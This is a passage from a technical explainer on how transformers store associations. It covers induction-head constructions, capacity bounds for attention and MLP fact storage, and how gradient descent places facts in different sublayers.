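The first attention layer processes all positions in parallel. At position 3, which contains b, the query includes $p_3$. $W_K^1$ pairs $p_3$ with $p_2$, so position 2 scores 1 and positions 1 and 3 score 0. After softmax, position 2 has a weight of only 0.58, and the others have 0.21 each. Multiplying $W_K^1$ by 10 raises the weight on position 2 to over 0.999. The constructed matrices need this kind of rescaling in long strings. At position 256, the same factor of 10 raises the weight on the previous position from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent.

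The layer then copies the content of position 2 to position 3, remapped by $R_1$. The residual stream at position 3 becomes

$$e_b + p_3 + R_1(e_a + p_2)$$

It now records that the current character is b and that the previous one was a.

In the second layer, the query comes from the final a, at position 5. $W_K^2$ pairs $e_a$ with $R_1e_a$, and only position 3 contains $R_1e_a$. The first a, at position 2, contains $e_a$ but not $R_1e_a$, so it does not match. With $W_K^2$ rescaled in the same way, nearly all the attention goes to position 3. The value matrix remaps everything there, so the result includes $R_2e_b$, which $W_O^2$ converts to $o_b$. The position vectors and the remapped a match none of the pairs in $W_O^2$, so they contribute almost nothing.

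The head adds $o_b$ to the residual stream at position 5, and the unembedding gives b the highest score. $W_F$ does not interfere if it contains no pairs for fixed triggers. For an ordinary character such as d, $W_F$ supplies the log bigram probabilities, which softmax converts back into probabilities. The attention head has no entry for d in $W_K^2$, so it spreads its attention almost evenly and adds only a weak blend of the characters so far.

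Random triggers make this harder. Any character may be a trigger, so $W_K^2$ has to include all of them, and $W_F$ has to keep their bigram probabilities. The head's prediction then competes with the bigram prediction. Suppose that in ordinary text, a is followed by b with probability 0.01 and by n with probability 0.2. $W_F$ adds $-4.6$ to the score of b and $-1.6$ to that of n, so the head has to add more than 3 to b's score to raise it above n's. Wang and Sato point out that the head in the original construction is too weak to do this unless $W_O^2$ is rescaled.

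Bietti and colleagues often saw trained models predict the character the head retrieved when that character was unlikely to come next in ordinary text. This rule is sensible because an unusual successor suggests that the character before it is a trigger.

### One layer and two layers

The accuracies given earlier, over 99 per cent for two layers and about 55 per cent for one, come from ordinary transformers with MLPs and one head per layer, on strings with three triggers each. With random triggers, the two-layer model still reached 95 per cent. The one-layer figure is far better than chance, perhaps because the successors of frequent triggers are unusually frequent in the string.

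One layer is at a disadvantage because the final *a* must find a character by what came before it, and no earlier layer has copied that information to the character's position. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove a theorem to this effect in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. They consider a string that alternates between markers and data bits and ends with a question mark. One of the markers is also a question mark, and the right answer is the bit that follows it.

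An attention head computes a ratio of two sums over positions, so the bits affect its output only through their contribution to each sum. That contribution is a short list of numbers whose length does not depend on how many bits there are. But the earlier question mark could be anywhere, so the same numbers must be enough to recover any of the bits. The number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the string. Adding an MLP after the attention layer would not help, because the proof holds for any function of the layer's output. A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, with precision that grows as the logarithm of the length. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer construction to induction heads that match several preceding tokens instead of one.

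The theorem does not fully explain the 55 per cent. One head, 128 dimensions and 32-bit numbers give a product of 4,096, far more than the string length of 256. A one-layer solution of this size may therefore exist, and the experiment shows only that training did not produce one.

The construction also explains why the induction head was selective with fixed triggers but not with random ones. $W_K^2$ contains only the triggers when they are fixed, but every character when they are random. Bietti and colleagues take the difference in selectivity as a sign of a memory inside attention. The observation alone does not show that the memory is there, because it comes from the ordinary transformer, whose embeddings and first MLP also learned during training and may have helped to mark the triggers.

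### Is the description empty?

Describing a trained matrix as a store of pairs may seem trivial, because any matrix is a sum of outer products. Bau and colleagues themselves write that "Any matrix W can be used as an associative memory". The problem is especially clear for $W_K^1$, because the 256 position vectors span the entire 128-dimensional space. Any $128\times128$ matrix is therefore a weighted sum of their outer products, whatever the model has learned.

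The form is no more informative in a trained matrix than in an untrained one. Gershman and colleagues summarise an exact result for linear layers, which shows that gradient descent always adds outer products to the initial matrix. Bietti and colleagues prove a version for a matrix between frozen input and output embeddings. At each step, the weight of the pair $(a,b)$ changes in proportion to how often $a$ occurs and to the gap between the true and predicted probability of $b$ after $a$. The trained matrix must therefore be a weighted sum of pairs, plus what remains of its random starting values.

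What the form leaves open is which pairs have large weights, and this is what the researchers tested. Their memory recall probe starts from the list of pairs that a matrix should contain according to the construction. For each pair, it multiplies the trained matrix $\hat W$ by the input and checks whether the right output has the highest score:

$$R = \frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal M} \mathbb 1\Big\{\arg\max_{j'} v_{j'}^\top \hat W u_i = j\Big\}$$

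Here $\mathcal M$ is the list, $|\mathcal M|$ is its length, and the indicator $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For $W_O^2$, the list has 65 pairs, and an unrelated random matrix would get about one of them right. The probe can fail even though the matrix is a sum of outer products. Gershman and colleagues similarly note that linear layers retain a trace of every training input but may be unable to retrieve it.

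After training, the predicted pairs had the dominant scores in all three attention matrices. The model learned the pairs in $W_O^2$ before those in the key-query matrices. The predictions from $W_F$ quickly became similar to the true bigram probabilities.

The matches were not perfect, which suggests that the probe does not simply confirm whatever training produced. $W_K^1$ learned the pairs for early positions much faster than those for late ones. The researchers suggest this is because attending to a trigger's first appearance, which tends to come early in the string, is usually enough. $W_K^2$ had weaker associations for some triggers, apparently the rarer ones, such as capital letters. The scores for $W_O^2$ and $W_F$ worsened slightly late in training. By then $W_F$ also receives the attention head's output and may use it to decide between the two predictions, which the constructed version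 does not do.

Wang and Sato trace the weakness at late positions to the way the model encodes position. In the idealised training that Bietti and colleagues analyse, with one gradient step per matrix, the association between positions $t$ and $t-1$ contains a factor of $1/t$. Wang and Sato replace the separate vector for each position with vectors for relative distance, such as "one step back". $W_K^1$ then only has to pair each character with that one vector, and the association is equally strong everywhere in the string. However, a character that never appeared in training has no pair in the matrix, so the model with relative positions fails to attend to the previous character, while the original model still can.

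The probe checks only that the right output scores higher than the alternatives, so a matrix could pass and still contain many other associations. With fixed triggers, the test of $W_K^2$ covers only the triggers, so it does not confirm that the other characters are missing from the matrix. The method also requires the researchers to know which vectors to test, which is easy here because they froze the embeddings and remapping matrices.

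They relaxed some of these simplifications. A model with a ReLU MLP, layer normalisation and trained embeddings gave similar probe results, so the pairs do not depend on the frozen vectors. A model with four heads per layer was harder to interpret. One first-layer head did most of the attending to the previous character, but several second-layer heads shared the induction behaviour. In a large model, it would be hard to predict which matrix should hold which pairs.

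Another difficulty is that trained embeddings can encode relations between tokens in their arrangement. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) argues that the associative view is enough to explain separate facts, but that interdependent facts seem to need a geometric account. The bigram task doesn't test this, since a model can learn each pair of characters independently.

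Editing a matrix is another way to test the description. Bau and colleagues treated one layer of an image generator as an associative memory and calculated how to overwrite one pair while changing the others as little as possible. Even for a layer with nonlinear steps, they restricted the change to a single outer product, whose direction depends on the key to be changed and the statistics of all the keys. After they pasted a hat onto a horse's head in one image and marked a few similar heads, the edited generator put hats on horses of various types and poses. There would be no reason to expect an arbitrary change to the matrix to generalise in this way. This evidence comes from convolutional layers in image generators, though, and does not show that attention matrices in language models can be edited in the same way.

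### Where linear memories fail

Each matrix in the construction is linear, so its output for a sum of embeddings is the sum of its outputs for each one. This is useful in a residual stream, where each matrix receives several embeddings at once and can respond to one and not the rest. But Bietti and colleagues point out that the matrix cannot return a new vector for a set of inputs. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ arrive together, it can only return $Wu_i + Wu_j$.

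Argmax decoding makes this less restrictive. Suppose that France and Japan each add 1 to the scores of their own capital and currency, that "capital" adds 1 to Paris and Tokyo, and that "currency" adds 1 to the euro and the yen. France and "capital" together then give Paris a score of 2, the euro and Tokyo 1, and the yen 0, so argmax picks Paris. The other three questions work the same way, so a linear memory can answer all four correctly.

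It fails when the effect of one input depends on the other. Cars in France drive on the right and have the steering wheel on the left, and in Britain both are reversed. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which an input raises the score of "right" over that of "left". Correct answers would require

$$\delta_{\text{France}}+\delta_{\text{drive}}>0, \qquad \delta_{\text{Britain}}+\delta_{\text{wheel}}>0$$

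$$\delta_{\text{France}}+\delta_{\text{wheel}}<0, \qquad \delta_{\text{Britain}}+\delta_{\text{drive}}<0$$

Adding the first two conditions shows that the sum of all four numbers is positive, and adding the last two shows that it is negative, so no linear memory can satisfy all the conditions, however many dimensions the vectors have.

An MLP can solve this with one hidden unit for each combination. In the construction that Bietti and colleagues propose, a unit's key is the sum of the embeddings in its set, rescaled to length 1, and a threshold $\theta$ filters out partial matches:

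$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{S} \sigma(k_S^\top x - \theta)\, z_S$$

The sum runs over the stored sets of inputs $S$, where $k_S$ is the key for $S$, $z_S$ is its output vector, and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU. If the embeddings are orthonormal and the input is France and "drive", the key for that pair has an inner product of 1 with the input. Keys that share only France or only "drive" have 0.5, and the key for Britain and "wheel" has 0. With $\theta = 0.5$, only the unit for France and "drive" is active, and the MLP returns "right". The same threshold can remove crosstalk between single embeddings. Bietti and colleagues offer this as a possible design and leave open how training would produce it.

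A linear memory is also sufficient if an earlier layer has combined the inputs into a single vector. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) relies on this in its description of factual recall in large language models, where one key encodes both the subject and the relation, such as the United Nations headquarters and "is located in", and a matrix maps that key to New York City. The paper treats the value and output matrices of attention and the weights of the MLPs as associative memories of this kind. It includes the value matrix by a symmetry argument, because Bietti and colleagues trained the output matrix but kept the value matrix frozen. When adding the scores of subject and relation would give the wrong answer, some nonlinear part of the network has to build a separate key for each combination before the linear matrix can store the fact.

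## How many facts each sublayer can hold

The models that Bietti and colleagues studied had to store associations for only 65 characters, but a language model has to store far more associations than its vectors have dimensions. Nichani and colleagues prove that attention matrices and MLPs can each hold a number of facts roughly proportional to their parameter count, and that a one-layer transformer can store facts in either.

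### More pairs than dimensions

A $d\times d$ matrix can return exact values for only about $d$ keys. In 128 dimensions, if the first 128 keys are linearly independent, a 129th key is a linear combination of them. The matrix must then return the same combination of their values, which is almost never the right vector. But with argmax decoding, a language model can still output the right token when the vector is badly wrong, as long as that token has the highest score.

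A plain sum of outer products stores $N$ pairs as $W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top$, where $f(x)$ is the output for input $x$ and all vectors are random with length 1. With $d = 128$ and $N = 1000$, a lookup returns the right vector plus crosstalk about $\sqrt{N/d} \approx 2.8$ times as long, so the result is useless as a copy of the stored vector. But the right output still scores about 1, while the crosstalk in any one score is typically only about 0.25, by the earlier estimate of $\sqrt N/d$.

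The right output has to score higher than all 999 wrong ones. The highest score among the wrong outputs is usually about 0.9, and the right output's score varies by about 0.25 from one input to the next. By this estimate, the memory gets about a third of its 1,000 inputs wrong. Capacity therefore depends on the number of competing outputs, which is why logarithms appear in all the results below.

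The first theorem of Nichani and colleagues concerns this memory. If the embeddings are random, no two inputs share an output, and $d^2$ exceeds $N$ multiplied by some power of $\log N$, then argmax decoding very probably finds the right output for every input. The proof looks at the margin, the right output's score minus the score of one wrong output. Its mean is 1 and its variance is about

$$\frac{2}{d} + \frac{2N}{d^2}$$

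When $d^2$ is much larger than $N$, a single comparison rarely fails. The logarithmic factor makes failure so rare that all roughly $N^2$ comparisons succeed.

Orthogonal embeddings would limit the memory to $d$ inputs, so storing more requires embeddings that overlap. The capacity may also fall to about $d$ if many inputs share an output. A stored pair normally adds a product of two small overlaps, one between keys and one between outputs, to a wrong token's score, but if the pair's output is that token, it adds the full overlap between the keys. Many such pairs make the errors large.

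Rounding each entry of the matrix to a number of bits that grows only as $\log d$ leaves every answer correct, so the theorem does not depend on very precise weights.

### The exact limit for a matrix

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, replace the unspecified logarithms with exact constants that hold as $d$ becomes large. They begin with a counting argument. A matrix chosen without regard to the pairs ranks the right output first with probability $1/N$, so it gets all $N$ pairs right with a probability of about $e^{-N\ln N}$. The matrix has $d^2$ adjustable numbers, so solutions should run out when $N\ln N$ is comparable to $d^2$. The full calculation gives these thresholds:

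| Matrix | Largest $N\ln N/d^2$ | Pairs at $d=128$ |
|---|---|---|
| plain sum of outer products | 1/8 | about 350 |
| best possible matrix | 1/2 | about 1,160 |

The 1,000 pairs in the example lie between the two limits, so a well-chosen matrix should be able to store them all, although the plain sum cannot. The figures for $d=128$ are approximate, because the formula becomes accurate slowly as $d$ grows. At the dimensions Giorlandino and colleagues tested, trained matrices stored more pairs than the formula predicts.

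A rough calculation explains the factor of four. The largest of $N$ random scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ times their typical size, which here is $\sqrt N/d$. In the plain sum, the right scores also fluctuate around 1, and the lowest falls below 1 by about the same amount. For the lowest right score to exceed the highest wrong score, twice this amount must be less than 1, which requires $N\ln N/d^2 < 1/8$. If every right score were exactly 1, only the highest wrong score would have to stay below 1, and the limit would be 1/2. The best matrix comes close to this case. Giorlandino and colleagues found that it raises each right score to just above the highest wrong score, with little variation, and leaves the wrong scores looking like random noise.

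They derived the limit from a simplified problem in which each input has its own set of competing outputs. Barnfield and colleagues proved that the limit is still 1/2 when all inputs share one set, as in a language model.

The output-value matrix of an attention head has an extra restriction, because its rank cannot exceed the length of the head's value vectors. This costs less than one might expect. With half the full rank, a matrix can still reach 0.46 instead of 0.50, and with a quarter it can reach 0.31. A quarter-rank matrix written as two factors has half as many parameters as the full matrix, so it can store more pairs per parameter. (For the shared set of outputs, Giorlandino and colleagues prove only that these values are achievable. Whether a low-rank matrix could do better is an open question.)

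### An MLP with more facts than units

Nichani and colleagues prove that an MLP with $m$ hidden units can store about $md$ facts, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Since the MLP has $2md$ parameters, it stores about as many facts per parameter as a single matrix, but widening it adds capacity without changing the dimension of the residual stream.

The idea of the proof is to choose the first layer at random and write all the facts into the second. Each unit's key $w_i$ is a random Gaussian vector, and its value is a sum over every stored fact:

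$$v_i = \frac1m\sum_x h_k(w_i^\top e_x)\,u_{f(x)}$$

Here $h_k$ is the Hermite polynomial of degree $k$. Hermite polynomials have a useful property. If $w$ is a random Gaussian vector, and $a$ and $b$ have length 1, then the average of $h_k(w^\top a)\,\sigma(w^\top b)$ is a constant times $(a^\top b)^k$. With enough units, the sum over units approaches this average, and the MLP behaves as a memory with a steeper match score:

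$$\mathrm{MLP}(e_x) \approx \text{constant}\times\sum_{x'} (e_x^\top e_{x'})^k\; u_{f(x')}$$

For the right fact, the inner product is 1 and stays 1 when raised to a power. For any other fact in 128 dimensions, it is typically about 0.09, and cubing it gives about 0.0007. Krotov and Hopfield used powers in the same way to suppress unrelated patterns in their energy function. Approximating the average with only $m$ random units then limits capacity more than crosstalk between keys does. This approximation adds an error of variance about $N/(md)$ to the margin, so capacity is proportional to $md$.

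The complete proof treats the MLP's output as a linear function of small changes to its initial weights (the neural tangent kernel) and assumes that the activation function is a polynomial of sufficiently high degree. Real MLPs use functions such as ReLU, which the theorem does not cover. Nichani and colleagues therefore trained ReLU MLPs and linear matrices to pair each input with its own output, and searched for the largest $N$ at which accuracy reached 99 per cent. As predicted, $N\log N$ grew in proportion to $md$ for the MLP and to $d^2$ for the matrix. When they limited the MLP to 32 possible outputs, $N$ itself grew in proportion to $md$.

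This construction bears on the dispute about single units because it writes a trace of every fact into every unit, so no unit has a meaning that a person could read off. If each unit stored one fact, an MLP with 128-dimensional vectors and the usual width of 512 would hold 512 facts. The construction holds close to $md$ facts, or about 65,000, up to logarithmic factors. Zhong and colleagues calculated that an MLP returns twice as much noise as signal, but they assumed one stored pair per unit and measured the error of the whole returned vector, whereas argmax decoding works with a much less accurate vector.

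### A recall task with a subject and a relation

Real questions usually combine two pieces of information. Nichani and colleagues model this with prompts that contain a subject, such as "France", and a relation, such as "capital", at random positions among noise tokens. After an end marker, the model must predict the answer, "Paris". To do this, it has to pick out the two relevant tokens and retrieve the fact they identify from its weights, because the fact is never in the prompt.

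There are $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, so there are $SR$ facts. Each relation has at most $D$ different answers. No answer belongs to two relations, so a token that names a capital never names a currency. Every token has a random embedding $\varphi$, which the model uses both to represent the token as an input and to score it as an output. The model has one layer of attention, with $H$ heads whose keys and values have length $d_h$, and possibly an MLP after it.

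### Storing the facts in attention

The attention-only construction first divides the subjects and relations into groups $G$, with one head for each group. The head's key-query matrix is

$$W_{QK} = \beta\,\varphi_{\text{end}}\Big(\sum_{z\in G}\varphi_z + \tfrac12\varphi_{\text{end}}\Big)^{\!\top}$$

where $\beta$ is a large number. The query comes from the end marker. A token in the head's group scores about $\beta$, the end marker itself about $\beta/2$, and every other token about zero. If the prompt contains a token from the group, the softmax puts nearly all the weight on it. If not, the head attends to the end marker, which gives it a harmless place to look.

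The output-value matrix holds the facts. It maps each subject or relation in the group to the sum of all its possible answers:

$$W_{OV} \propto \sum_{z\in G}\;\sum_{a\in A_z} \varphi_a\,\varphi_z^\top P$$

$A_z$ is the set of answers that go with token $z$, and $P$ is a random map of rank $d_h$ that also sends the end marker to zero, so a head with no match outputs zero.

For "France" and "capital", one head raises the score of every answer to a stored fact about France, and another raises the scores of all capitals. Only Paris is raised by both. The proof shows that crosstalk changes each head's contribution by at most 0.2, so Paris scores at least 1.6. A token raised by only one head scores at most 1.4, so argmax picks Paris. The model stores the fact as two separate links, from France to Paris in one matrix and from "capital" to Paris in another.

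This is the additive scheme used earlier for the questions about capitals and currencies, and it has the same weakness. The rule that relations may not share answers excludes cases where the scheme would fail, such as which side of the road a country drives on and which side its cars' steering wheels are on. France's list and each relation's list would contain both "left" and "right", so the two answers would have the same score.

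### Storing the facts in the MLP

In the other construction, the heads select tokens in the same way but do not look up answers. Their output-value matrices copy the subject's embedding into one half of the space and the relation's into the other half. The MLP then receives the sum $\tilde\varphi_s + \tilde\varphi_r$, and its weights follow the same recipe as before, with one match score for each half:

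$$\mathrm{MLP} \approx \text{constant}\times\sum_{s',r'} (\tilde\varphi_s^\top\tilde\varphi_{s'})^{p}\,(\tilde\varphi_r^\top\tilde\varphi_{r'})^{k}\;\varphi_{a(s',r')}$$

Here $a(s',r')$ is the answer for subject $s'$ and relation $r'$, and $p$ and $k$ are fixed powers. Because the formula multiplies the two match scores, a stored fact contributes substantially only if both subject and relation match. For example, the currency of France contributes almost nothing to a question about its capital. This construction treats each combination of subject and relation as a separate key, so it also works when relations share answers.

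### What each store costs

Suppose there are 1,000 subjects and 100 relations with up to 50 answers each, which makes 100,000 facts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorems require the following:

| | Facts in attention | Facts in the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| embedding dimension $d$ | at least 100, the larger of $R$ and $D$ | no such minimum |
| total width of the heads $Hd_h$ | at least 1,100, or $S+R$ | at least 1,100, or $S+R$ |
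| size of the store | $Hd_h\,d \approx 110{,}000$ | $md \approx 100{,}000$ |

The total number of parameters is $4Hd_h\,d$ for attention and $2md$ for the MLP. (The MLP's width must also be at least the number of facts that share any one answer, which is about 20 on average here.)

Attention needs the width of 1,100 wherever the facts are stored, because the heads have to distinguish every subject and relation from the noise tokens. An MLP can't do this because it processes each position separately. The embedding dimension has to be large enough for a single vector to hold all the answers that go with a subject (up to $R$) or a relation (up to $D$) without too much interference between them.

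Attention therefore becomes inefficient when $D$ is larger than $R$. With 500 possible answers per relation instead of 50, the number of facts is still 100,000, but $d$ must be at least 500 and the attention store grows to about 550,000. Specifying the facts takes only about 1.6 times as many bits. The MLP does not have this problem because it doesn't have to list all the answers to a relation in one vector.

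If $d$ is 100 in both designs, the attention layer of the MLP design already has $Hd_h\,d = 110{,}000$, so in principle it is large enough to store all the facts itself. By the table's estimates, the MLP is necessary only when the embedding dimension is smaller than $R$ or $D$.

These numbers describe how the requirements grow, not how large a working model must be. The formal attention theorem multiplies them by the sixth power of a logarithm, a factor of more than ten million for a problem of this size. Experiments are needed to show whether the trade-off exists at realistic sizes.

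### The trade-off in trained models

Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with many different ratios of attention to MLP parameters. For each model, they searched for the largest set of facts it could learn with at least 99 per cent accuracy. They used equal numbers of subjects and relations, eight answers per relation and prompts of 32 tokens. The number of facts grew linearly with the total parameter count across a wide range of model shapes. Growth was also linear when they varied the number of heads, used as many answers per relation as subjects, or used many more subjects than relations.

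They also fixed a set of 1,024 facts ($S = R = 32$, $D = 8$) and varied the size of each sublayer separately. Models with fewer parameters in one sublayer could still reach nearly perfect accuracy if they had more in the other. But below a certain attention size, accuracy fell regardless of the size of the MLP, as expected from the requirement on $Hd_h$.

The theorems require one sublayer to be large enough to store every fact. The experiments suggest that the combined size of the two sublayers matters instead, and Nichani and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can store facts in both at once. This is a reasonable inference, but they measured only accuracy. They did not check which facts each trained matrix stored, or whether the heads used overlapping lists of answers. They leave locating individual facts to future work.

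### No memory can do much better

Nichani and colleagues limit how much any design could store by counting bits. If each of $N$ inputs has an output drawn at random from $M$ possibilities, specifying all the pairs takes $N\log_2 M$ bits. A model that stores fewer bits can't recall every pair correctly, whatever its architecture. Their linear and MLP memories match this limit up to logarithmic factors, so a cleverer design couldn't store far more.

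For the recall task, the bound is about $SR\log_2 D$ bits, plus a term for recording which tokens are possible answers to each relation. In the example with 100,000 facts, the first term is about 564,000 bits. An MLP with $md = 100{,}000$ has 200,000 parameters, so each parameter would have to store almost three bits.

The bound is on the total number of bits, so it allows fewer parameters if each has higher precision. Earlier work on memorisation in neural networks showed that about $\sqrt N$ parameters are enough to store $N$ labels, but each parameter then needs about $\sqrt N$ bits of precision. Nichani and colleagues consider such constructions unwieldy and, at ordinary precision, impossible to learn. The count also leaves out the embeddings, which they treat as fixed vectors shared by the whole network. A model that trains its embeddings can store some of the facts in them.

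When there are more facts than a memory can hold, it makes the fewest errors by keeping the most frequent ones. In *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2024) studied how the error of an outer-product memory depends on its size and the amount of training data. If the $x$-th most common association occurs with a probability proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha > 1$, a memory with room for the $B$ most common ones fails on a share of queries proportional to $B^{1-\alpha}$. Halving the failures therefore takes twice the capacity when $\alpha = 2$ and four times the capacity when $\alpha = 1.5$.

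Nichani and colleagues prove that no memory of $B$ bits can reduce the loss faster than this, up to constant factors. The rule helps explain why larger models might improve smoothly rather than in jumps, since each increase in size adds rarer facts. But the number of parameters needed for a given capacity depends on the task. Cabannes and colleagues study many inputs that share a few outputs, where a linear memory may hold only about $d$ associations. Doubling $d$ then quadruples the number of parameters but only doubles the associations.

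### MLPs that store facts without training

The MLP construction of Nichani and colleagues proves that a fact-storing MLP exists, but it is inefficient in practice. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues report in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, a summary of their paper *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), that the construction needs over 100 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent, even with the random spherical embeddings it was designed for. They also found that it failed entirely with unevenly distributed embeddings, like those inside language models.

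Their own design has two steps. An encoder maps each key to a code of about $\log F$ numbers, where $F$ is the number of facts. A linear decoder then expands the code into a vector close to the right value. Random projections preserve the differences between $F$ vectors well enough for about $\log F$ numbers to identify each one. The MLP therefore has to fit only $F\log F$ numbers in total and needs parameters in proportion to $F\log F$, which matches the lower bound for parameters of fixed precision.

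Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler recipe that achieves the same rate. "Hebbian" is another name for a memory that stores pairs by adding their outer products. They use a gated MLP, a relative of the SwiGLU design, with two random matrices $A$ and $G$ in the first layer:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = B\,(Ax\odot Gx), \qquad B = \sum_i v_{f(i)}\,(Ak_i\odot Gk_i)^\top$$

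The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, $k_i$ is the key of fact $i$ and $v_{f(i)}$ its value. The second layer is a plain outer-product memory, but its keys are the $m$ numbers that the first layer computes. The match score between two keys is approximately the square of their inner product. For random embeddings, Garcia and colleagues prove that the smallest margin over all facts is at least

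$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

with $C$ a constant. The margin is positive, and the MLP stores every fact, once $md$ is large enough relative to $F\log F$. For other embeddings, the required size increases with the square of several penalties for crowding. If the keys overlap twice as much as random ones and nothing else changes, the MLP needs four times as many parameters.

The most economical version does not use random first-layer matrices. It chooses all the matrices by least squares to suit the particular keys and values. The comparisons, for equal numbers of facts, are as follows:

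| | MLP alone | MLP in a transformer block |
|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues' construction, relative to the least-squares version | 10 to 104 times as many parameters | 15 to 63 times as many |
| least-squares version, relative to a trained MLP | about 6 to 10 times as many | at most 3 times as many |

Gradient descent therefore still finds smaller stores than any of these recipes. The optimal rate only describes how size grows with the number of facts, so two stores can both achieve it and still differ in size by a large constant factor.

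Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP is a Hebbian memory of a set of examples, after a correction for correlations among its hidden units. The stored values in the theorem are the MLP's own outputs, and the equation holds for any set of inputs varied enough for the correction to exist. Like the fact that every matrix is a sum of outer products, the theorem therefore gives no information about what a trained MLP has learned. The capacity results do not depend on it.

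### Using a built memory inside a transformer

Inside a transformer, an MLP must recall the right fact from an inexact key, because attention always puts some weight on other tokens, which adds error to the query. Garcia and colleagues tested this with a simpler recall task, in which a single key token among junk tokens determines the answer. They inserted fact-storing MLPs of different widths into a frozen attention block. An MLP that got every exact key right with a margin just above zero still gave many wrong answers in the block. Accuracy in the block matched accuracy on exact keys only when the margin was clearly positive. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a shorter account of the work, Garcia, Liu and colleagues put the tolerable query error at roughly $\sqrt{d/(F\log F)}$, where $F$ is the number of facts. With $d$ fixed, storing 100 times as many facts therefore requires attention to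 be more than ten times as precise.

Dugan and colleagues found a related tradeoff when they spread the output embeddings further apart. An MLP could then store more facts, but its output became more sensitive to small changes in the input, and transformers had more trouble learning to use the MLP.

They also had to alter the transformer before it would use the MLP's facts at all. They removed the residual connections so that information could not bypass the MLP, and they froze attention's value and output matrices at the identity because the attention layer could otherwise have stored the facts itself. After these changes, one-layer transformers reached over 99 per cent accuracy. The need to freeze those matrices is practical support for the claim that attention can store facts, though the researchers do not report how much it stored without the restriction.

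An MLP that holds all the facts is easy to replace. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on synthetic sentences about books and their authors, with a frozen fact-storing MLP inside it. They then replaced that MLP, without further training, with one in which a tenth of the facts were different. The new model scored 0.999 on a measure that combines changing the right facts, leaving the others intact and handling paraphrases. AlphaEdit, the best of the other editing methods they tried, scored 0.550. Replacing the MLP raised perplexity on the words that did not express facts by only 2 per cent.

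The swap works because the MLP held the facts from the start and attention learned to query them there. An ordinary transformer trains both sublayers together, and if both have room for a fact, capacity does not determine where gradient descent will store it.

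## How training decides which sublayer stores what

Gradient descent changes all the trainable matrices at once, each in the direction that most reduces the loss. When several matrices could store the same association, most of it tends to end up in the matrix that receives the strongest and least noisy gradient for it. The prediction error then shrinks, and so do the updates that would have stored the association in the other matrices. In small transformers trained on artificial tasks, this process tends to leave the MLP storing frequent associations with the current token and attention storing rules that depend on the wider context.

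### How a gradient step stores a pair

Consider a single matrix $W$ between fixed input and output embeddings, trained to predict the next token. The loss is the cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token. Bietti and colleagues show that a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix as follows:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\sum_{a,b} p(a)\,\big(p(b\,|\,a)-\hat p(b\,|\,a)\big)\; o_b\, e_a^\top$$

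Here $p(a)$ is the frequency of token $a$, $p(b\,|\,a)$ is the true probability that $b$ follows it, and $\hat p(b\,|\,a)$ is the model's prediction. $e_a$ and $o_b$ are the input and output embeddings. Each step strengthens the pairs the model underestimates and weakens those it overestimates.

Suppose the embeddings are orthonormal, $W$ starts at zero and there are four possible next tokens, so the model initially gives each a probability of 0.25. "France" makes up 10 per cent of the inputs, and "Paris" always follows it. With $\eta = 10$, the first step raises the weight of France–Paris by $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.75$ and lowers the weights of France's other three pairs by 0.25 each. The probability of Paris rises to 0.48, so the next step adds only about 0.52 to the France–Paris weight. If "Peru" makes up 1 per cent of the inputs and "Lima" always follows it, the first step raises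 Lima's probability only to 0.27.

The loss is convex in $W$, so with suitable steps the matrix approaches the minimum. If the embeddings are nearly orthogonal, the predicted probabilities at the minimum match the true ones for both rare and frequent tokens, although predictions for frequent tokens converge sooner.

The same training run can also be written out input by input. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the error signal for the $n$-th training input $x_n$, multiplied by the learning rate. The trained layer's output for a new input $x$ is then

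$$Wx = W_0x + \sum_n (x_n^\top x)\,\varepsilon_n$$

This is the exact result behind *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*. It has the form of attention without a softmax, with the training inputs as keys and the errors as values. When the inputs are single token embeddings, every occurrence of "France" has the same key, and summing the errors for each token gives the pair weights in the first formula.

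Neither formula favours one sublayer, because attention and MLPs both contain linear layers. What differs is the input that each matrix receives.

### Averaging out irrelevant inputs

A matrix inside a transformer usually receives a sum of embeddings, and only some of them help to predict the answer. Bietti and colleagues prove that gradient descent can filter out the rest. Suppose there are $N$ equally common answers and $W$ starts at zero. After one step,

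$$W_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_k o_k\,(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^\top$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average input when the answer is $k$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average over all inputs. The matrix stores only the difference between the two averages, so anything equally common with every answer cancels.

In one example, a model has to name the character it is given. Its input is $e_y + p_t$, the embedding of character $y$ plus a vector for a random position $t$ unrelated to the answer. The average input for each character and the average over all inputs contain the same mix of position vectors, so subtracting the second from the first leaves only the character's embedding minus the average embedding. With 65 characters, the right answer then scores about $0.015\eta$ and each wrong one about $-0.0002\eta$, whatever the position.

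This calculation assumes unlimited data. In a small batch, one character may happen to appear mostly at early positions, and the step would then store a false association between that character and those positions. The number of examples required to average out such accidents depends on how much irrelevant material the matrix's input contains.

### The order of learning in the bigram task

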